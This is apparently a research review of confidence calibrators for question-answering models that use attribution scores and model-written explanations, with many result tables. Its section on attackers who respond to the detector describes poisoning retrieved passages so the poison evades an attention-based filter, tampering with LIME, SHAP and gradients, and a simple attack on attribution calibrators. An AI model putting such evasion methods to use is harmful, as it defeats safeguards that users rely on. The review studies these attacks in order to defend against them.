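| Confidence score | Accuracy of the right-or-wrong prediction | AUC | F1 at 25% coverage | F1 at 50% | F1 at 75% |
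|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 62.6 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 70.4 |
| Seven inputs | 63.2 | 76.8 | 81.4 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| 85 inputs, with text properties | 63.6 | 77.4 | 82.9 | 76.1 | 71.7 |
| 163 inputs, with SHAP | 69.3 | 82.9 | 91.2 | 82.8 | 75.0 |
| 163 inputs, with LIME | 70.3 | 83.9 | 92.3 | 84.2 | 75.9 |

The base model's answers matched the reference exactly 62.1% of the time, which is also the accuracy of a rule that calls every answer right. The scores without attributions are barely higher. Across the splits, LIME beat the 85-input control by 6.7 ± 1.6 points of accuracy and 6.4 ± 1.4 points of AUC, and SHAP beat it by 5.6 ± 1.8 points of accuracy and 5.5 ± 1.3 points of AUC.

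The most confident quarter of the LIME calibrator's answers had an F1 of 92.3, about the same as the base model's on unattacked SQuAD questions. If a system received 1,000 attacked questions and answered 250, LIME's lead of 9.4 ± 2.3 points over the control would be equivalent to about 23 more fully correct answers. On TriviaQA, the gain from the same two million masked runs was three answers.

A perfect ordering of these answers would score 93 or 94, given the base model's exact-match and F1 scores. The LIME calibrator therefore closed more than half of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ordering, compared with about a seventh on the natural datasets. It also needed few labels. With 100 graded answers it scored 78.7, better than the 85-input control with 500. With 300 it scored 82.7.

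The scores of all the trained calibrators may be inflated, because a forest may have been trained on one version of a question and tested on another. Jia and Liang attacked 1,000 questions, but Ye and Durrett's set has 2,560 examples, so many questions must occur more than once with different added sentences. Ye and Durrett describe their splits as random and don't mention grouping by question. This overlap probably doesn't explain LIME's lead, because the 85-input control could have benefited from it too, and its inputs describe the question directly.

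### Why names in the question help

Jia and Liang inspected 100 attacks that had fooled one of their models. The added sentence had a changed name in 75 of them, a changed number or date in 17, and an antonym of a question word in 33. A changed name is useful to a calibrator because it can affect the two competing answers in opposite ways.

Suppose a model chooses only between the true answer and the fake one, and the name in the question raises only the true answer's raw score, because the misleading sentence contains a different name. The invented figures below are for one model that relies on the name and another that barely uses it.

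| | Relies on the name | Nearly ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score of the true answer | 8 | 6 |
| Raw score of the fake answer | 7 | 7 |
| Answer chosen | true | fake |
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Raw score of the true answer with the name masked | 6 | 5.5 |
| Probability of the same chosen answer with the name masked | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Effect of the name on the chosen answer | +0.46 | −0.09 |

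MaxProb is the same in both columns. The attribution to the name is strongly positive for the true answer and slightly negative for the fake one, and a forest trained on a few hundred examples can easily learn that difference. This fits the importance ranking for this dataset, where attribution to proper nouns in the question ranked first, ahead of the answer probabilities.

The signal is weaker when the attack changes something other than a name. Mudrakarta and colleagues found that attacks also succeed when the question contains a word that the passage lacks. One question asked which hotel the Panthers stayed at, but the passage never used the word "hotel". Adding a sentence about the Vikings staying at "Chicago hotel" changed the model's answer. The model probably relied heavily on "hotel" for its wrong answer, so the total attribution to the question would look normal even though the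 model ignored the team's name.

### Training on one kind of error and testing on another

The gains above come from a calibrator trained on 500 examples of the same attack it was tested on. Ye and Durrett also trained the calibrator on natural questions and tested it on attacked ones, and vice versa. The table gives the AUC for each setting.

| Trained on | Tested on | MaxProb | Seven inputs | 85 inputs | 163 inputs, LIME | Base model fine-tuned |
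|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 70.9 | 70.5 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 64.2 |
| HotpotQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 70.9 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 56.6 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 76.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 75.1 | 74.1 | 71.4 | 65.8 |

Every other method scored below MaxProb, which needs no training. Ye and Durrett find this unsurprising because the attack is so synthetic and specific. A rule such as "distrust an answer that ignores the names" works well when most passages contain a rival sentence with another name, but it rejects correct answers on ordinary passages with only one plausible answer.

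Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in calibrators that did not use attributions. Their best calibrator, which used vectors averaged over the input, had an AUROC of 65.2 on attacked questions when trained on the same attack. Its AUROC was only 55.1, not far above chance, when it was trained on 6,000 questions from six natural datasets, and its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 37.3% to 27.5%.

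Results on one attack may not hold for a slightly different one. Jia and Liang retrained a question answering model on passages with misleading sentences, and its F1 under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used a different set of fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers it was trained on. A calibrator that uses part-of-speech features has no information about a sentence's position, so it can't learn the first shortcut. But it does use the answer's length, and fake answers from a fixed list may have distinctive lengths. Ye and Durrett did not test a modified attack.

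### Why the mixed tests look better

In another experiment, calibrators that had not been trained on the attack did very well on it in mixed tests, where half the questions are ordinary SQuAD questions.

| Foreign data in training | Foreign data in the test | MaxProb | Seven inputs | 85 inputs | 163 inputs, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 85.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
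| TriviaQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 85.0 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 90.9 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | 85.0 | 88.8 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | HotpotQA | 87.5 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 91.9 |

LIME features raised the AUC on the mixture from 85.0 to 91.7 when HotpotQA was the known out-of-domain data. In the transfer test, a LIME calibrator trained only on HotpotQA scored 68.8, compared with 70.9 for MaxProb. These results don't conflict, because the experiments differ in both training and testing.

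The mixed calibrator's training data consisted of 1,000 ordinary SQuAD answers and 1,000 HotpotQA answers. An attacked passage is a SQuAD passage with one sentence added, so what this calibrator learned about how the correctness of SQuAD answers depends on the question may still apply. The calibrator in the transfer test was trained on 500 HotpotQA answers and none from SQuAD.

The two test sets also measure different abilities. The mixed test had 2,560 ordinary questions, on which the base model's F1 is about 92, and 2,560 attacked ones, on which it is 68. A calibrator that ranked all the ordinary questions first, and ordered the answers at random within each half, would have an AUC of about 88.5. If it also ordered the ordinary half perfectly, it would reach about 92 without any ability to tell right from wrong among the attacked answers. A score of 91.7 therefore doesn't prove that the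 calibrator has this ability, which the transfer test required. Training on the mixture and testing on attacked questions alone would settle the matter, but Ye and Durrett don't report that experiment.

The mixed result is still useful in practice, where most questions are ordinary and a few are adversarial. The attributions account for nearly all of it. When the known data were natural, the text properties added nothing to MaxProb, and LIME beat the 85-input control by 6.6 points with HotpotQA and 5.6 with TriviaQA. Its lead was only 3.0 points when the training data included the attack, because the text properties were then informative on their own.

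### Fine-tuning on the attack

A developer who controls the base model can do better by fine-tuning it. When Ye and Durrett fine-tuned the SQuAD model on the same 500 adversarial questions, its exact-match accuracy rose from 62.1% to 77.3% and its F1 from 68.0 to 84.3. With MaxProb as the confidence score, its AUC was 92.7, compared with 83.9 for the LIME calibrator. (Their comparison table gives 82.9 for LIME, which is the SHAP figure from their main results.) A RoBERTa model with no SQuAD training reached only 41.1 when trained on the same 500 questions.

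Repeated questions could inflate the fine-tuned model's score more than the calibrator's, since a model can memorise an answer it saw paired with a different misleading sentence. The model fine-tuned on the attack also lost about ten points of AUC on HotpotQA, as the transfer table shows.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, found even larger gains by fine-tuning ELECTRA-base (110 million parameters) on a mixture of ordinary and attacked questions. Exact match on attacked questions rose from 68.9% to 88.4%, and to 89.9% with an added training objective aimed at reducing confusion between names. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions also rose, from 85.5% to 90.0%. However, the mixture contained 10,570 ordinary questions, the same number as in the SQuAD development set they tested on, so overlap may have inflated these figures. They also tested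 only on the kind of attack they had trained on.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

Jia and Liang's sentences were not written to fool a calibrator. The closest evidence on attackers who know about the detector comes from systems in which a language model answers from several retrieved passages. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) measured the attention from the answer's words to each passage and removed passages with an abnormally large share. Given a clean set of passages and a poisoned one, their score identified the poisoned set 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

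With one poisoned passage in ten, existing attacks succeeded in up to 88% of cases against an undefended system. With the filter, they succeeded in 5% to 7% of cases on average, depending on the dataset. Choudhary and colleagues then designed attacks that tried to spread the attention more evenly while still producing the wrong answer. These succeeded up to 35% of the time, but they took roughly a thousand times as long to prepare and required full access to the model and the other passages. An attacker can therefore partly hide the signal, but the preparation time and access required would deter many.

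Other work studies manipulation of the attributions themselves, usually by the model's owner. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes classifiers of tabular data that behave differently on the artificial inputs both methods rely on, which moved SHAP's top ranking away from a sensitive feature in 84% to 100% of cases. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues manipulated gradients by merging a small extra network into a SQuAD model. The F1 stayed at 85.2, but simple gradients ranked the first word of the question as most important in 49% of cases instead of 0.5%. Integrated gradients hardly changed.

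This kind of tampering is a smaller threat to a calibrator than to a human auditor. A forest learns from graded answers, so meaningless attributions won't improve its predictions, and its developer will notice this on held-out questions. The danger is that the model changes after the calibrator has been trained.

Someone who writes a passage has less control but is a more likely adversary. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that small changes in wording could reorder LIME's explanations of text classifiers, in one case moving a word from fifth place to first. Sarpong and Commey review similar results for gradient methods, where tiny changes to the input alter the attributions but barely change the prediction. Mudrakarta and colleagues showed that attackers can also use attributions to find which question words to keep in a misleading sentence.

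No published study seems to have attacked an attribution-based calibrator for question answering. The simplest attack may need no optimisation. Jia and Liang's crowdworkers rejected any added sentence that contradicted the passage, so each one had to differ from the question in some detail, most often a name. Someone planting false information can contradict the passage and attach the false answer to the name in the question. The model would then rely on the name and still be wrong, and a calibrator trained on adversarial SQuAD would probably assign the wrong answer higher confidence.

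## Attention and gradients as cheaper sources of features

LIME and SHAP features require about 2,000 runs of the base model per question. A developer with white-box access can compute attention weights and gradients with a small fraction of that computation, so Sachdeva and colleagues tested whether these scores help a calibrator as much as SHAP scores do. They followed Ye and Durrett's design, with RoBERTa trained on SQuAD as the base model and a random forest trained on 500 graded answers. Besides adversarial SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, they used Natural Questions, NewsQA and BioASQ.

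### One calibrator, five sources of scores

The features are again attribution scores summed by segment and part of speech. Only the method of computing the scores changes. The baseline uses only the base model's probability for its answer. The table gives the coverage-F1 AUC for the base model trained on SQuAD alone. The last row averages over the five datasets without planted sentences.

| Dataset | Probability alone | SHAP | Scaled attention | Raw attention | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
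|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 68.5 | 84.3 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 |
| HotpotQA | 74.0 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 74.6 |
| Natural Questions | 70.1 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| NewsQA | 71.3 | 75.2 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| BioASQ | 72.1 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Average of the five natural datasets | 69.2 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.5 |

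On natural questions, the source of the scores hardly matters. The five averages are within 0.7 points of each other. SHAP beats scaled attention by a point on HotpotQA and trails it by about a point on NewsQA and BioASQ. The calibration results don't include standard deviations, and gaps this small are probably noise. Someone who already has the model's weights has little reason to spend days computing SHAP scores for such questions.

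On Adversarial SQuAD, by contrast, SHAP leads all four methods that need less compute by more than six points of AUC. The gap is larger in the accuracy of predicting whether an answer is right, where the SHAP calibrator scored 75.0% and the others between 65.1% and 66.0%. The base model answered 66.6% of these questions correctly, so trusting every answer would have matched or beaten the other four calibrators.

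The way each method probes the model may explain the gap. SHAP masks random groups of tokens, so some masked copies of the input hide much of the misleading sentence and keep the true one, and others do the reverse. The answer's probability across these copies shows that the two sentences push the model toward different answers. Input times gradient and scaled attention describe small changes around the full input, where the misleading sentence already determines the answer. Integrated gradients moves further from the input, but it fades all the words in at the same rate and never runs the model with one sentence present and the other absent. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

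### How much of the gain comes from attributions

Sachdeva and colleagues raised AUC on TriviaQA by 13.5 points over probability alone by adding SHAP features. Ye and Durrett's rise on the same dataset was 1.5 points. Sachdeva and colleagues don't report a calibrator with input-property features alone, so their result doesn't isolate what attributions contribute. Part of the rise may come from information about the text contained in the attribution sums.

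On TriviaQA, the base model got only 39% of the answers exactly right, and its probability was almost useless for telling which ones. Predictions based on that probability were correct 60.1% of the time, while predicting that every answer was wrong would have been correct about 61% of the time. Almost any extra information about the passage might have improved these predictions.

On adversarial SQuAD, Ye and Durrett's control, which used text properties but no attributions, scored 77.4. The four attention and gradient methods scored between 77.8 and 78.1 with a somewhat stronger base model. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but attention and gradients quite possibly added nothing to the word counts on these questions. SHAP scored 84.3, far enough above the control that its attributions very probably did help.

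The close agreement on natural questions raises a similar doubt. Attribution methods often disagree about which tokens matter, yet the forest did equally well with any of them. Perhaps summing the scores over parts of speech removes most of the disagreement, or perhaps the forest relied on information that any set of scores would have given it. A calibrator given random scores would distinguish these explanations, and running it would have taken almost no compute.

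### A better-trained base model needs attributions less

Sachdeva and colleagues also retrained the base model on SQuAD plus counterfactual questions, which are altered versions of the originals. For each SQuAD question, a retrieval model fetched related passages and a small generator wrote a question for each passage. They kept the passage whose question was closest in wording to the original. Given one example, a language model then wrote a new question and answer for that passage. For example, a question about which team Barcelona beat to win the UEFA Super Cup became one about which team won it in 2015.

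A filter removed questions that the passage could not answer, and a further check restored those for which at least two of three models reproduced the generated answer. This left 47,000 usable questions from LLaMA, 44,000 from GPT-NeoxT and 71,000 from Flan-UL2, all language models with 13 to 20 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers trained another base model on 87,000 questions from an older method, Retrieve-Generate-Filter (RGF), whose questions stay closer to the originals. In a hand check of 50 questions from each source, about 20% of RGF's were faulty, compared with under 5% of those from LLaMA and Flan-UL2.

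| Source of extra training questions | Natural datasets: probability alone | Natural datasets: SHAP | Natural datasets: scaled attention | Adversarial: probability alone | Adversarial: SHAP | Adversarial: scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SQuAD only) | 69.2 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 68.5 | 84.3 | 78.1 |
| RGF | 75.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 67.3 | 83.0 | 77.6 |
| LLaMA | 78.0 | 78.8 | 78.7 | 71.6 | 84.0 | 78.1 |
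| GPT-NeoxT | 78.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 71.3 | 84.7 | 79.0 |
| Flan-UL2 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 74.9 | 85.4 | 79.1 |

After the base model was trained on questions from the three language models, its probability alone scored about 78 on natural datasets, higher than any attribution calibrator reached with the original base model. SHAP features then added between 0.3 and 1.5 points, compared with 6.3 before. On HotpotQA, the Flan-UL2 model's probability alone (81.6) scored higher than the SHAP calibrator (81.1). Much of the apparent value of attributions on natural questions therefore came from making up for a poorly trained model's confidence, which extra training also corrected without adding computation per question.

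Some of the rise in AUC comes from better answers rather than better ranking. The Flan-UL2 questions raised F1 on HotpotQA from 63.8 to 69.2, which would raise AUC by the same 5.4 points even if the answers were ordered at random. But on TriviaQA, the AUC from probability alone rose by 14.9 points while F1 rose by 7.5, so the ordering must have improved as well.

The extra questions helped much less on adversarial SQuAD. Probability alone improved by at most 6.4 points, and SHAP features still added 10 to 16. Attributions seem to remain useful against planted sentences even after extra training of this kind.

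### Averaged embeddings of the most important tokens

To restore some of the word meanings that sums by part of speech discard, Sachdeva and colleagues gave the calibrator a short numerical summary of the words that the attribution method ranked highest:

1. Rank the tokens by attribution.
2. Keep the top 10% of the passage tokens and the top 20% of the answer tokens.
3. Take the vector that represents each of these tokens.
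4. Shorten each vector to ten numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most.
5. Average the shortened vectors and add the ten numbers to the calibrator's inputs.

They left out question tokens because including them made the calibrator worse, and found that ten components worked better than 100. They report this feature only for the base models trained on questions from LLaMA, GPT-NeoxT and Flan-UL2.

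On natural datasets, adding the ten embedding features changed AUC by at most half a point. On adversarial SQuAD, it raised AUC by about 3 points for SHAP features and about 5 to 7 points for the faster methods. With Flan-UL2, the AUC of scaled attention rose from 79.1 to 85.8, slightly above the 85.4 that SHAP reached without the embeddings. A developer with white-box access could therefore match SHAP alone on these attacks in hours instead of days.

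The result may not extend far beyond this attack. Because the fake answers come from a fixed list, a forest given information about the answer's embedding can learn to associate "Central Park" with wrong answers after a few failures in training. Transformer token vectors can also encode position, and the misleading sentence always comes last. Jia and Liang's retrained model had seemed to exploit both regularities.

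It is also unclear how much attribution contributes to the gain. Zhang and colleagues had improved calibrators by averaging vectors over all tokens, without importance scores. Sachdeva and colleagues averaged over important tokens but did not compare this with averaging over all tokens or over randomly chosen ones.

### Macro-average calibration error

Sachdeva and colleagues judged the calibrators by a further measure, macro-average calibration error, which Si, Min and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Re-Examining Calibration*. With c as the confidence in an answer, it is

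MacroCE = ½ × [average of (1 − c) over right answers + average of c over wrong answers]

Lower is better. If right answers have an average confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, the error is ½ × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.25. Right and wrong answers count equally, however many there are of each. Rearranging the formula makes its meaning plainer:

MacroCE = 0.5 − ½ × (average confidence in right answers − average confidence in wrong answers)

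Si and colleagues designed their measure to expose systems that give every answer the same confidence, because expected calibration error can give such systems good scores. On their measure, these systems always score exactly 0.5, whatever the confidence is. In their test on Natural Questions, giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on held-out data reduced expected calibration error from 30.4 to 2.0 on a scale of 100, the lowest error of any method in the comparison.

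The measure barely changes for Sachdeva and colleagues' original base model. On adversarial SQuAD it was 0.474 for probability alone, 0.471 with SHAP features and 0.476 with scaled attention. On TriviaQA it rose from 0.539 for probability alone to 0.545 with SHAP features and 0.558 with scaled attention. Taken at face value, the features improved the ranking of the answers but not the probabilities assigned to them.

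The TriviaQA figures seem implausible, though. An error of 0.545 would mean that wrong answers received 0.09 more confidence on average than right ones, even though the calibrator ranked answers far better than chance and classified 72% of them correctly. The values seem to track the base model's accuracy instead. They are below 0.5 on adversarial SQuAD, where most answers are right, close to 0.5 on HotpotQA and BioASQ, where about half are, and above 0.5 on the three datasets where most are wrong. This pattern would appear if c were the probability the forest assigned to whichever label it predicted, "right" or "wrong". If so, the flat numbers are not evidence either way about the probabilities.

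The scale of the confidence scores matters less for a system that only withholds doubtful answers, because only their order counts. It matters when people see the scores. Si and colleagues showed annotators 100 questions with model answers and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. The annotators' F1 was 0.46 with no confidence score, 0.48 with the raw score and 0.58 with a score from Si and colleagues' own method.

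Si and colleagues' method needs no attributions. It compares the answers from five snapshots of the model saved during training and gives a confidence of 1 if enough of them agree with the final answer and 0 otherwise. On Natural Questions it lowered macro-average calibration error from 44.5 to 31.7, while a classifier with hand-made features had an error of 45.0. The measure favours all-or-nothing scores, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need a confidence in the middle to express real uncertainty.

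### Attributions inside the training objective

Attributions can also shape the base model's confidence directly. Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, start from the idea that a model should be confident only when some words point strongly to its prediction. During training, they compute a score for each example i:

t(i) = ‖aᵢ‖ × cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the model's confidence and aᵢ is the list of scaled-attention scores, normalised to add up to 1. The length ‖aᵢ‖ is 1 if a single token has all the attribution and 0.1 if 100 tokens share it equally. For every pair in a training batch where the model is wrong on example i and right on example j, they add a penalty of

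max(0, t(i) − t(j))²

The penalty discourages the model from being more confident, based on more concentrated evidence, when it is wrong than when it is right. It adds no computation after training and requires no separate calibrator.

Li and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning, but not on question answering. BERT's expected calibration error fell from 2.54 to 1.11 on the inference dataset it was trained on, and from 7.09 to 2.65 on an unfamiliar one. The changes on the other two unfamiliar datasets were smaller, such as 12.62 to 11.64 on HellaSWAG, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a text. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards with a single constant reduced the 11.64 to 2.11, but did not improve ordinary BERT's calibration. Accuracy stayed about the same throughout.

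These results don't show whether the method would help decide which answers to withhold. BERT was right on only about 35% of HellaSWAG questions, so it could reach a low calibration error by assigning a confidence near 0.35 to all of them. Li and colleagues don't report how well the method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. They also did not compare it with a calibrator trained on attributions, because computing the attributions would have taken too long.

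### Whether a useful feature has to be faithful

Li and colleagues chose scaled attention partly because it had been more faithful than other methods in earlier tests, meaning its scores better reflected what the model used. But even an unfaithful score can help a calibrator if it rises or falls with the chance of an error.

Raw attention is a good test of this because researchers have long disputed whether it explains anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested recurrent networks, an older type of model, and found that the rank correlation between attention and gradients on question answering datasets was only 0.17 to 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings. For one negative film review, two very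 different sets of weights, one centred on "waste" and the other on "was", gave the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in 2019 that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. According to the 2022 survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, they had trouble training networks whose attention differed greatly from the original. They also found that a simpler network did better with the original's attention weights than without them, so the weights must contain information about the words. On some datasets, equal weights for every word worked about as well as learned ones. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that theory has not settled the dispute.

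On natural questions, the forest did nearly as well with raw attention as with SHAP. Either the dispute has little bearing on calibrators, or the scores contributed too little on those questions for their quality to matter.

Sachdeva and colleagues tried to find out which properties of an explanation make it useful, with two measures that come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations. Let f be the probability of the model's original answer:

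comprehensiveness = f(full input) − f(input with the top-ranked tokens masked)

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, f(full input) − f(top-ranked tokens only))

Suppose the answer's probability is 0.80. If it falls to 0.35 when the top tokens are masked and to 0.70 when only those tokens remain, comprehensiveness is 0.45 and sufficiency is 0.90. Sachdeva and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They never masked the question or the answer, so the measures test only the ranking of the other words in the passage. The table gives SHAP's averages over all six datasets.

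| Source of extra training questions | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUC of the SHAP calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SQuAD only) | 0.35 | 0.51 | 76.9 |
| RGF | 0.44 | 0.41 | 78.5 |
| LLaMA | 0.32 | 0.54 | 79.7 |
| GPT-NeoxT | 0.30 | 0.56 | 79.5 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 80.3 |

They conclude that high sufficiency indicates a better calibrator, and that calibrators work better with concise explanations. The comparison between RGF and the three language models fits this. The model trained on SQuAD alone does not, because it has higher sufficiency than Flan-UL2 but the lowest AUC of the five. The rank correlation between sufficiency and AUC is only 0.1.

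Comparing such scores across models is unsound in any case, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Normalized AOPC* using two linear models with four inputs each. The inputs contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. These true contributions are a perfectly faithful explanation of both models. But removing the inputs one at a time, starting with the most important, gives an average drop of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second depends mostly on a single input. In real sentiment classifiers, the highest possible score on short texts was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Comparisons of attribution methods within a single model mostly stayed the same after the paper corrected for these differences.

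Comparing methods within one model is also more informative here. For the original base model on adversarial SQuAD, comprehensiveness was 0.34 for SHAP and between 0.33 and 0.38 for the four methods that need less computation. Sufficiency was 0.40 for SHAP and 0.39 for each of the others. SHAP's features beat the rest by six points of AUC, but one could not have predicted this from either measure.

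Domain shift makes the measures even harder to interpret. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar text but often found higher scores. For a BERT classifier trained on Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness of one gradient-based method was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on short film-review sentences and 0.23 on full film reviews. Randomly assigned scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19, so the method's lead was 0.04 each time. Presumably the classifier's probability changed more easily on unfamiliar text, whichever words were masked.

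Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend reporting a random baseline, which Sachdeva and colleagues did not do. In some cases random scores beat attention. Scaled attention, however, scored higher than random and every other method on nearly all the datasets, familiar or not. But when used in calibrators, it did no better than SHAP on natural questions and clearly worse on adversarial ones.

They also tested whether faithfulness predicts usefulness for a different purpose, by training a new classifier on only the words that each method ranked highest. Of 36 rank correlations between faithfulness scores and classifier performance, only four were statistically significant, and some were negative. Each correlation compared just five methods, so only a very strong relationship could have been significant.

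Both measures can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that raised the comprehensiveness of randomly assigned scores from 0.05 to 0.65 on one dataset while the model's F1 stayed at 58.2. Nobody has an incentive to do this to a calibrator's features, but the result makes a high value on either measure weak evidence of faithfulness.

Faithfulness might still matter when a calibrator is applied to data it was not trained on. A feature that reflects how the model reached its answer has some reason to keep predicting errors there, while one that only happened to correlate with errors in the training data may not. LIME calibrators transferred between TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Sachdeva and colleagues report no such test, so it is unknown whether calibrators that use attention or gradients would also transfer.

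## Written explanations as evidence about the answer

Attribution methods identify which words an answer depended on. A large language model can also write an explanation of its own answer, and a calibrator can check that text against the passage. The explanation takes one run of the model and the check is little more than counting words, so this needs far less computation than LIME, which runs the model on 2,048 masked inputs. But a model can write a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached the answer.

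Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, built such a check for models that answer from a prompt containing a few solved examples. If the examples include explanations, the model also writes one, before or after its answer. They tested GPT-3 and three other large models of the time, and did most of their analysis on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

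### False explanations and wrong answers

Before automating anything, Ye and Durrett read the explanations themselves. They used 250 questions from an adversarial version of HotpotQA, each with two paragraphs that hold the answer and two misleading ones. They called an explanation factual if it was true to the passage, and consistent if the answer followed from it. When InstructGPT explained first and answered second, 62.0% of its answers were right and 79.6% of its explanations were factual, and the two judgements agreed on 80.0% of the questions. Those percentages imply these counts:

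| | Factual explanation | Explanation not factual |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 152 | 3 |
| Wrong answer | 47 | 48 |

When the explanation was false, the answer was almost always wrong. But about half of the wrong answers came with a true explanation, so even a perfect fact-checker would miss them. For example, when asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, InstructGPT correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, then answered Atzerodt. Consistency would catch this error, but it was the weaker predictor overall, agreeing with correctness on 68.4% of questions.

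### The overlap score

To approximate factuality without a human reader, Ye and Durrett count shared words. For an explanation E made of sentences s, and a passage made of paragraphs P, the score is

v(E) = min over s of [ max over P of |s ∩ P| / |s| ]

Each sentence's score is the largest share of its tokens found in any one paragraph. The explanation's score is its lowest sentence score, because one false step is enough to invalidate a chain of reasoning. Unlike the overlap share described earlier, which is computed from token attributions, this score can be computed from the text alone.

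One of their examples shows what the score can and can't detect. The question is about the nationality of the photographer who made the artwork for the song "Crestfallen". One paragraph names her as Yelena Yemchuk, and another describes Yemchuk as a Ukrainian professional photographer, painter and film director. A misleading paragraph describes a Croatian photographer in the same words. InstructGPT answered "Croatian", explaining that Yemchuk did the artwork and that "Yelena Yemchuk is Croatian photographer".

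If we leave out "first" and "second" and ignore the possessive, six of the seven words in the first sentence occur in the paragraph about the song, a fraction of 0.86. The table compares the model's second sentence with three invented alternatives.

| Second sentence of the explanation | True? | Its score | Score of the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelena Yemchuk is Croatian photographer | no | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
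| The same with "Ukrainian" | yes | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0.86 |
| The passage's full description of Yemchuk, with "Croatian" swapped in | no | 10/11 = 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Yemchuk comes from Ukraine | yes | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The false explanation scores only 0.06 less than the true one. If the model had copied the whole description and changed one word, their scores would have been equal. A true statement that paraphrases the passage scores lowest. The example also shows why each sentence has to be scored against a single paragraph. The false sentence would score 1.00 against the whole passage, because "Croatian" occurs in it. Ye and Durrett call the overlap a weak signal and suggest that a strong natural language inference model should do better.

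The calibrator combines this score v with the probability p of the answer in a linear model:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

W and b are the learned weights. For question answering, p and v are each a single number, so the calibrator mainly learns how much a low v should count against a high p, which takes very few labels.

### What the check added in 2022

The adversarial HotpotQA results below are areas under the accuracy-coverage curve, averaged over five sets of training examples, with standard deviations across those sets.

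| InstructGPT on adversarial HotpotQA | Labelled questions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without explanations | 6 | 59.6 ± 2.4 |
| Prompt without explanations, using the most similar labelled questions as examples | 64 | 61.3 ± 0.9 |
| Explanation before the answer | 6 | 64.4 ± 2.9 |
| The same, with a calibrator that uses text embeddings | 64 | 66.1 ± 3.2 |
| The same, with the overlap calibrator | 64 | 68.8 ± 3.0 |

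Writing explanations raised AUC by 4.8 points, but accuracy rose by about as much, from 53.2% to 58.2%, so the gain came from better answers and not from a better ranking of them. The overlap calibrator then added 4.4 points by ranking alone. A linear calibrator with p as its only input would keep the answers in the same order, so it isn't needed as a control. At 58.2% accuracy, a perfect ordering would give an AUC of about 90, so the overlap calibrator closed roughly a sixth of the remaining gap. It scored 2.7 points higher than the embedding calibrator, which follows Zhang and colleagues' design, but that difference is less than one standard deviation of either result.

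On e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with human-written explanations, the calibrator can change the predicted label, so it is evaluated by accuracy. With 128 labels, the overlap calibrator reached 68.5% and a probability-only calibrator 65.4%. With 32 labels they were about equal, at 64.2% and 64.4%. It is unclear what the overlap score measured on this dataset. Ye and Durrett note that explanations of sentence pairs don't really involve factuality, and the overlap may partly have revealed which label the model had chosen.

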